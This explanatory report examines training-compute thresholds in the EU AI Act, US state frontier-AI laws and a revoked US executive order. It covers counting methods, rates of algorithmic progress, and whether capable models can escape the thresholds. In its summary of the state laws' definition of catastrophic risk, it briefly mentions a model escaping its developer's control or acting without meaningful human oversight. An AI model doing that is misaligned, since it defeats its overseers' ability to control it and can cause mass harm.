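# Training-compute thresholds as regulatory triggers if future AI needs far less compute

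## What training-compute thresholds are and which laws use them

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule that applies to artificial intelligence (AI) models trained with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. Developers of these models take on extra duties, such as testing them for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents to a public authority. The European Union and California have such rules in force, and New York and Illinois have enacted rules that take effect on January 1, 2027. The United States federal government had one from October 2023 until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order that contained it. The numbers in these rules range from 10^23 operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) to 10^26.

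### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a pattern called the architecture. Training sets those numbers. The computer feeds the model data, usually text cut into short units called tokens, compares the model's prediction with the text that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Most of this work happens in pre-training, which is one long run on a broad mass of data. Developers then run shorter rounds of fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of a particular task, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Inference comes after training, when the finished model computes replies to users' requests without changing its parameters.

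Training and inference both consist of simple arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a decimal point. The laws count the total number of operations, which is easily confused with the speed that chip makers advertise, in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; on that analogy, a chip's rating is the car's top speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), by two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a week would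 take about 53,000 such chips, and reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would take ten times as many.

Generating a single reply takes far less computation than training a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, however, that all the replies a popular model generates over its life can take several orders of magnitude more computation than its training did. None of the laws below counts the computation from ordinary use.

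### Two ways to count

The most detailed official instructions for counting are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the EU's AI Act. They do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They describe two methods. One starts from the machines:

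training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach on average. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another, so the share is well below 100%; the Commission assumes 50% in its own examples. The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

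The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When the model predicts a token (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct each parameter (the backward pass) takes about twice as many, or four more. The Commission gives this formula only for large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token. The formula overcounts operations for models that send each token through only part of the network.

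Both methods can be applied to a hypothetical model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula based on model size and training data gives 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the firm used 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, for 32 days (about 2.76 million seconds) at 50% utilisation. The formula based on hardware then gives 20,000 × (2.76 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5, which is also 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This is well above the European threshold and a little over a quarter of the American one.

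The two results agree because of the figures the example assumes. In practice, utilisation is the weak point, because a rental record gives an outsider the number of chips and the dates but little about how fully the chips were used. At 35% utilisation, the same cluster would have performed only 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP over the same 32 days. The two methods can give very different results. One of the Commission's examples, "Model H", has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 hours of H100 time, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For the formula based on parameters and tokens to give the same total, the developer would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest data set among the Commission's other examples. It seems more likely that the chips ran far below half speed, or that they spent much of their time on work that the formula leaves out.

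Heim and Koessler think the details of the counting method are not critical, because the compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold every year, so a counting error amounts to a few months' growth. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30%. This tolerance is reasonable for a model far from the 10^25 FLOP threshold but less so for a firm that wants to stay just under it, since a reported 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP is consistent with a true figure slightly above the threshold.

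Drafters face a harder choice over which computation to count. The Commission's general rule is to include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This covers fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data that is not publicly available. If a firm generates 100 samples, trains on the best ten and discards the rest, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The Commission excludes safety tests and failed experiments. When a model is made by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model, the Commission also excludes the compute used to train that larger "parent" model. The three American states use shorter wording, which covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies.

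Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the known statistical relationships link ability to pre-training compute alone, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total and 14% in the largest ordinary case they know of, and that downstream firms fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would overwhelm everyone involved. The second argument holds only as long as the stages after pre-training add little compute. Heim and Koessler also say that enhancements after pre-training can add as much ability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Counting the compute used for those enhancements raises the total by only a few per cent, so neither way of counting reflects much of the added ability.

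### The laws and the duties they set off

| Law | Trigger | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2). Applies since August 2, 2025 | More than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute; the developer may rebut the presumption | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its infrastructure against attack |
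| European Commission guidelines on the AI Act, July 2025 | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text; an indicator only | Keep technical documentation; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023. Revoked January 2025 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the federal government on training activities, the security of the weights and the results of adversarial testing |
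| California SB 53. In effect since January 1, 2026 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | All covered developers: a transparency report at release; safety incidents reported within 15 days. Above $500 million revenue: a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026. From January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in California, but incidents reported within 72 hours. Above $500 million: also a disclosure statement filed with the state and a share of its costs |
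| Illinois SB 315. From January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in New York. Above $500 million: also a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The AI Act uses training compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. It puts its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Because nobody can measure this directly, Article 51(2) says that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is "presumed to have high-impact capabilities". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will pass it. Firms reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the run begins and,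 if the estimate is below the threshold, to monitor compute during the run.

A developer can contest the presumption with actual or forecast test results, but it must prove that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model harmless, because adopting safeguards is one of the duties that come with the classification. If the developer succeeds, the duties end, though the Commission can reverse its decision when the facts change. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce these rules with fines.

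The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as an indicator of which models are general-purpose. The Act attaches some basic duties to every general-purpose model and defines such a model by its "significant generality", a test that a small developer cannot easily apply to its own work. The Commission therefore picked a number typical of models with about a billion parameters. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the larger models did not always use more compute. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, while one with 600 million exceeds it because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. The Commission had consulted on a lower number and raised it after concluding that the models just below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits. The figure is deliberately a weak indicator. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only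 to turn speech into text exceeds it, but the Commission does not treat that model as general-purpose if it does nothing else well.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the first working example of a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government and share the results of their adversarial tests. These figures were interim, to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote its own definition. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A specialised biology model takes much less compute to train than a chatbot, so a single threshold for both would have missed the dangerous biology models. Setting a separate threshold works when the drafter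 can identify the dangerous field in advance.

California adopted the order's threshold after the order was revoked. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both integer and floating-point arithmetic. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". A model above the threshold counts as a frontier model regardless of its capabilities, and the definition gives developers no way to rebut this.

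New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally combined the 10^26 threshold with a requirement that a model had used more than $100 million of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, dropped the cost test, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as close to California's law. The text of the amendments, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's definition almost word for word. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances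 frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois number back to Executive Order 14110. All three states now use this figure, which the order set as an interim threshold before it was revoked.

All three state laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

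The laws also use revenue to decide which duties apply. A frontier developer of any size must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report serious safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million, must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk and summarise the results for the public and the state. Illinois alone requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Penalties also depend on revenue. In New York and Illinois, the main penalty clause, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, applies only to large frontier developers. If a smaller firm with a 10^26 model fails to report an incident, it breaks the law but cannot be fined under that clause.

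### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute as a trigger, and much of it also appears in the legal texts. Their most important reason, which they admit is also the most disputed, is that a model's training compute correlates with its ability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink along a smooth curve as training compute rises together with data and parameters, a pattern known as scaling laws. Models that predict better tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can also do more harm, through misuse or because more people rely on them.

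Training compute is less closely linked to practical ability than to prediction error. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3. Smaller versions scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying skill grew steadily. That may be right, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because practical outcomes, such as whether a sum is correct or a cyberattack works, are also all-or-nothing.

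Another advantage of compute thresholds is that a developer knows its compute budget before training starts, whereas test scores are available only once there is a model to test. The largest runs use tens of thousands of chips, and no firm commits that much money without estimating the compute it needs. The AI Act relies on this advance knowledge when it asks for notification before training is complete. An early trigger also lets a law require precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft.

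Outsiders can also check compute. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and it can confirm those figures without seeing the customer's data or the design of its model. The hardware method uses these figures, so it is more useful for verification than the other method, which needs parameter and token counts that only the developer holds. Compute is also harder to game than a test score. A developer could make a model do badly on a particular test without reducing its real abilities, but cutting the compute makes the model worse. Heim and Koessler say this is true "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". That condition is important because a given ability needs less compute as methods improve.

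Finally, a high threshold spares small firms, because compute costs money. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, at 2024 chip rental prices and excluding staff and experiments. California's legislature included the same aim in its findings, as "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also added a revenue test, which suggests that it did not trust compute alone to separate rich developers from poor ones. It had good reason not to, because the price of a given amount of compute keeps falling. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definition, the statute requires it to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A definition based on the danger a model poses would do badly on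 all three.

Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk." They describe a chain in which compute correlates with prediction error, error with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is loose. The link between ability and risk depends heavily on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to do harm with it, whether defenders gain more from it than attackers, and how well hospitals, banks and governments can absorb an attack. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. The developer's obligations should then depend on tests of what the model can do and an assessment of the risk.

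Heim and Koessler therefore argue that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the duties it triggers should be. A compute threshold can trigger notification, testing and a risk assessment. It can also trigger a few precautions, provided that the developer may drop them if the tests find nothing. It should not by itself forbid a release. Other fields of regulation already work this way. In its ecological risk assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and studies the site closely only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users in the Union. Heim and Koessler also think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all, since a biased hiring tool, for example, does harm regardless of how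 much compute was used to train it.

The existing laws follow this advice fairly well. The state laws mainly require disclosure, and the framework that a large developer must publish has to describe the capability thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could be catastrophic. The compute threshold therefore determines which developers are covered, and those developers use their own tests to identify dangerous models. The EU requires more, since developers of systemic-risk models must reduce the risks as well as study them, but what they must do depends on what their assessments find.

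In 2024 the researcher Sara Hooker questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler, writing partly in reply, say she overlooks that the thresholds are meant only as a filter. This is a good answer on false positives, since catching some harmless models does little damage if the next step is a test. It is a much weaker answer on dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because a filter does nothing about the models it lets through.

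### Misses and false alarms

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model, or it can raise a false alarm by singling out a model that adds no unusual danger. For any fixed measure, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Whether a model counts as a miss depends on what the law targets, which differs between the EU and the American states. The EU targets high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models at the time, and the Commission says expressly that it does not read the phrase as a fixed level. A model two years behind the leaders is therefore not a miss under the EU's definition, even if its capabilities caused alarm two years earlier. The states use a fixed standard of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, so an old, cheap or small model that can help someone cause that much harm would be as much a miss in 2030 as in 2026.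 California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

False alarms are the easier problem to manage because the regulator or the developer can discover them by examining the model and finding nothing alarming. The burden is some paperwork and testing, and in the EU the developer can then ask to leave the class. The American state laws offer no such exit, which matters more as more models pass 10^26. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful do so today and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Unless all of these are unusually dangerous, the state laws will produce more and more false alarms, though the revenue test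 reduces the effect.

When a threshold misses a dangerous model, nobody has to notify, test or report, so unlike with a false alarm, the first evidence of the error may be the harm itself. This is a reason to set a light-touch filter's threshold lower than if false alarms and misses were equally bad. A regulator also cannot judge a threshold by looking only at the models above it, because the good behavior of 30 frontier models doesn't show whether models trained with 10^24 operations are safe.

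Dangerous abilities could appear in models below the threshold in four ways. Better algorithms could let a developer reach the same ability with less training compute. A model trained with modest compute could gain ability by using much more computation when it runs, which the laws do not count. A developer could build a small model, or derive one from a larger model by distillation or fine-tuning, that has much of the larger model's ability but little recorded training compute. Researchers could also discover a new way of learning that needs far less compute, so that the relationship between compute and ability behind the scaling laws no longer holds. Heim and Koessler allow for such a change but expect it to come gradually, which would give lawmakers time to respond. Any threshold justified by their argument also depends on that expectation.

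## How better algorithms lower the compute an ability needs

Researchers usually express the speed at which better training methods reduce the compute an ability needs as a yearly efficiency gain, g. If the cheapest model with a certain ability needs C0 FLOP today, then after t years of steady progress it needs

C(t) = C0 / g^t

If better algorithms divide the compute an ability needs by g each year, the requirement falls tenfold in 1 / log10(g) years. With g = 3, it falls to a third each year, so it would drop from the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP to the European one of 10^25 in about 2.1 years.

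| Yearly gain (g) | Time for the requirement to halve | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Requirement after three years, starting at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 3.0 months | 0.8 years | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10^20 |

President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 FLOP threshold three years ago, in October 2023. Even at g = 3, the slowest rate in the table, an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP then would now need less than the European threshold.

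### How researchers estimate the gain

The four rates come from published estimates. They differ partly because the data are poor and partly because the researchers measured different things.

The estimate near 3 covers only pre-training and leaves out everything developers do afterward. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collects the prediction errors of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of English text. It starts with a scaling law and lets each parameter and each training token count for more in later years. For example, if one parameter were as effective as 1.5 parameters a year earlier, and one token as effective as two, then one operation would be as effective as three, because compute is proportional to parameters × tokens. The researchers tried about 90 versions of this model and kept the one that best predicted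 results they had held back. In that version, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a yearly gain of about 2.8 times, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

Other estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, compares it with a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and a figure of about 3× from a study of AI prices. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the price study tracked what customers pay to run models, not what developers spend to train them.

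Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability with practical tests, known as benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and programming. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the ability gained per unit increase in ln(compute), and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that one developer built with the same recipe. Three such families had enough data, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Their average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. A developer who wants only to keep capability constant can therefore cut ln(compute) by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, each year, which divides the compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

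That figure is very uncertain because k is based on twelve models from one company. Llama 2 alone gives a gain of 4× a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the range across the three families is 1× to 50×. At 1×, the compute an ability needs never falls, while at 50× the ability needs a tenth as much after seven months. The researchers also assumed the same gain at every scale of training because they lacked the data to test this. They left out models they knew were distilled from stronger ones.

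The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The post uses training-compute estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, it fits a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. At the median level, the compute needed fell 16× a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement gave 57×, which the title rounds up.

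*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability score falls, and its estimates for individual scores range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The largest is for a score of 45, which xAI's Grok 3 reached in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. Training methods did not improve tenfold in that week, so most of the apparent progress was a difference between the two companies. Even so, when the author removed Grok 3 and another unusually large model, the weighted average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. A critic in the comments agreed that 3× was too low but thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to well-known tests and because test questions leak into training data. The author's overall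 estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Comparing models from one company avoids some of these problems. Alibaba released the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and it scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. Before fine-tuning, the two models scored about the same, so better reasoning at the time of use does not explain the whole reduction. A tenfold reduction over that period is equivalent to about 40× a year, although later models can also benefit from training on text that earlier models generated.

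The 6× and 60× estimates measure different things. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated how much improved methods help developers at the frontier, where nobody has yet built the next model. The MIRI estimate covers how quickly the compute needed to copy an existing ability falls. Copying is easier because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. A drafter who wants to catch the most advanced models needs the frontier rate, while one worried about a particular dangerous ability needs the catch-up rate, because that ability is still dangerous when someone reproduces it with less compute.

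None of these rates is safe to project far ahead. At 60× a year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 4.6 × 10^20 after three years, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3. That is hard to believe, which suggests that a rate measured over a few months includes one-off savings. Progress also comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The total gain was also much smaller for small training runs. A regulator who assumes a steady g may therefore overestimate progress for several years and then badly underestimate it.

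### Who gets a new ability first

When an ability becomes cheaper, both small and large developers benefit. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, so the developers with the largest budgets also advance. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had earlier described the same two effects for training data.

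Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with a "Capability X" that three kinds of developer reach at different times. Suppose that Capability X needs 10^27 FLOP today and that g is 6. A leading company with 10^26 FLOP reaches it in 1.3 years, a mid-sized firm with 10^24 in 3.9 years, and a research group with 10^22 in 6.4 years. The delay between any two of them depends only on g and the ratio of their compute. A hundredfold difference in compute means a delay of 2.6 years at g = 6 and 1.7 years at g = 16.

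Leading companies also increase their compute budgets. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020. If the company in the example grew at that pace, it would reach Capability X in about eight months.

Pilz and colleagues measure cost in dollars, so they count cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. They report that the number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP at $70 million in 2024 prices. At g = 3, the same ability needs 10^25 FLOP after 2.1 years, which would have cost $7 million in 2024 and costs about half that on the newer chips. A threshold in FLOP doesn't reflect the fall in chip prices, and it doesn't stop a developer with $4 million from building, below the threshold, what once took $70 million.

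The leaders' advantage can weaken on tasks with a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful, because followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues also accept that a few dangerous abilities may appear first in specialised models that need little compute. Their example of a powerful specialised model is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took about 10^20 FLOP to train. Secrecy helps leaders keep their advantage because their improvements reach others more slowly. OpenAI published the architecture and data behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023.

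Leading developers may be able to use their stronger models for defence, for instance by finding weaknesses in software before attackers with weaker models do. This probably won't work everywhere. In biology, a weak model might help someone design a toxin for which even a strong model cannot quickly find a cure. The leaders' advantage doesn't protect anyone from harms of that kind, and the number of people who can cause them depends on the access effect, in which better algorithms let more people reach a given ability.

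### What follows for a threshold

A threshold meant to cover frontier models can stay in place for some time while algorithms improve, because the leading developers use the better algorithms too. A developer below the threshold can match the leaders only if its methods are more efficient than theirs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If a leader's methods stay equally efficient at that scale, a model just under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need methods 50 times as efficient to match it. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year (g = 6), that is a lead of 2.2 years. A model just under the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need methods only five times as efficient, a lead of about 11 months. The European threshold therefore leaves much more room for error in covering the frontier.

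This reasoning also assumes that leading companies continue to put most of their effort into very large training runs. They can instead spend compute on experiments that make a smaller final run more effective. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, an analyst describes companies "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training recipes. The European Commission excludes failed experiments from its count. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI's computing capacity grew roughly seventeenfold over 2024 and 2025, and about half of it went to research and development in 2025. A company can thus multiply its computing power without a similar rise in the training compute that the law counts for each model.

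A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger ages much faster. If the cheapest model with a dangerous ability needs C0 FLOP and the threshold is T, every model with that ability stays above the threshold for

log(C0 / T) / log(g) years

This period is zero when C0 equals T. If a dangerous ability first became possible at 10^26 FLOP, the American state thresholds would begin to miss models with that ability as soon as methods improved. The European threshold would cover them for another 2.1 years at g = 3, or ten months at g = 16.

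Drafters can make a threshold last longer by setting it well below the compute at which they expect danger, but the margin they need grows quickly. To last five years, the threshold must be 243 times lower than that level at g = 3 and almost 7,800 times lower at g = 6. For an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, that means about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in the slower case and 1.3 × 10^22 in the faster one. The faster case puts the threshold below the Commission's indicator for ordinary general-purpose models, so it would cover academic projects and many harmless commercial models. At the catch-up rates in MIRI's post, no practical threshold would last five years.

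### Hooker's critique

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds draws on this progress in small models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. She also objects that no government had given a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. By her account, no model in use at the time met the American threshold.

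Hooker's main evidence is that some small models outperform much larger ones. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beats Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, easily beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best scores from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credits better training data, fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences, and distillation from stronger models, none of which adds much to the compute count. She expects a new architecture eventually to change the relationship between compute and performance altogether.

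This evidence against a compute threshold is weaker than it first appears. Hooker compares parameter counts, but a small model can use a great deal of compute if trained on enough text, as one of the European Commission's examples did. She also compares open models only with one another, not with the strongest closed models of 2024. Her examples clearly demonstrate the access effect, but they do not show small developers overtaking the leaders.

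Hooker's stronger objection to compute thresholds is that researchers have a poor record of forecasting the scale at which practical abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, appear. Many scaling studies are based on fewer than 100 models. Some skills improve predictably with scale (she cites programming, which has done so over ten orders of magnitude of compute), but others improve erratically. Regulators therefore can't derive the right threshold from scaling laws, even if those laws hold exactly.

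Hooker also gives evidence of false alarms. Training xTrimoPGLM, a model of proteins, used about six times the compute set by the executive order's lower threshold for biology models, but she sees no sign that it or others near the threshold are much riskier than earlier models. Compute needs also vary by subject. Models that cover many languages need extra compute for each one, so a single threshold may apply to a model because of its breadth and miss a more capable programming model. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that changes as the field does, and would combine compute with other measures.

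Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that a first filter only has to include the developers who will encounter new dangers first. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* supports this by pointing out that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. It suggests setting the threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what GPT-5 was expected to need, testing every model above it, and raising it if the tests find no dangerous abilities. Testing every new model would be too expensive for start-ups and mostly a waste of effort.

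This is a reasonable defence of a frontier filter, and Hooker's examples do not refute it. But it covers only the first appearance of a dangerous ability. The article explicitly leaves aside what to do when such abilities reach smaller models. The defence also holds only if the most capable models are still the ones trained with the most compute, which can be checked against recent data.

### Models above and below the thresholds

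The table sets compute estimates beside scores on the Artificial Analysis index, as they stood when MIRI's author collected them in late 2025.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Thresholds exceeded | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | More than 10^25 FLOP | EU | 21.5 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | More than 10^26 FLOP | EU and American | 45 to 50 |
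| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | About a tenth of Grok 3's | EU | 49.9 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | EU and American | 65 or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (DeepSeek) | September 2025 | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | None | 65.9 |

Grok 3 was the first model known to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP in training, according to Epoch AI. It came sixteen months after the US executive order set that threshold. A week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 on this index with training compute below the threshold.

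DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is a harder case for the EU. It took less compute to train than GPT-4 had two and a half years earlier, and it scored three times as high. It reached the same level as Grok 4 twelve weeks later with about 1/130 of the compute. The steady formula cannot account for that, because a 130-fold saving should take 2.7 years at g = 6 and more than a year even at g = 60. Either xAI used its compute inefficiently, or DeepSeek benefited from the work of others, or both.

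Estimates for other leading companies' models also suggest that xAI used compute inefficiently. On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, Grok 4 scores 2.51, the same as OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 scores 2.65. On Epoch AI's index, which uses the same method with a different scale, Grok 4 scores 147.4 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Yet Transformer describes GPT-5 as the smaller model and reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Among the leading models of 2025, then, ranking by training compute no longer matched ranking by ability. Hooker was right about this, and the historical pattern that the reply to her relied on had weakened within a year.

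DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so anyone with enough chips can run or alter V3.2-Exp. Its delay behind closed models therefore gives a rough idea of how far open-weight models lag. The lag was twelve weeks measured from Grok 4, and five and a half months measured from o3, which Epoch AI dates to April 2025 and scores about level with Grok 4. This is a single comparison based on general benchmarks, and the lag on a specific dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Both lags are much shorter than the 2.1 years that a drafter using an estimate of g = 3 would expect even a tenfold saving to take.

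Several features of the data make the newer and smaller models look better than they are. The index includes tasks in which a model uses software tools, and hardly anyone trained models for these in 2023, so GPT-4's low score exaggerates the progress since then. The compute estimates mostly leave out computation used after pre-training. For models that can reason at length, the index uses the score at the highest reasoning setting, which takes far more computation per question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 50 with this reasoning and 41 without it. Some of the apparent fall in training compute is therefore a shift of computation from training to use.

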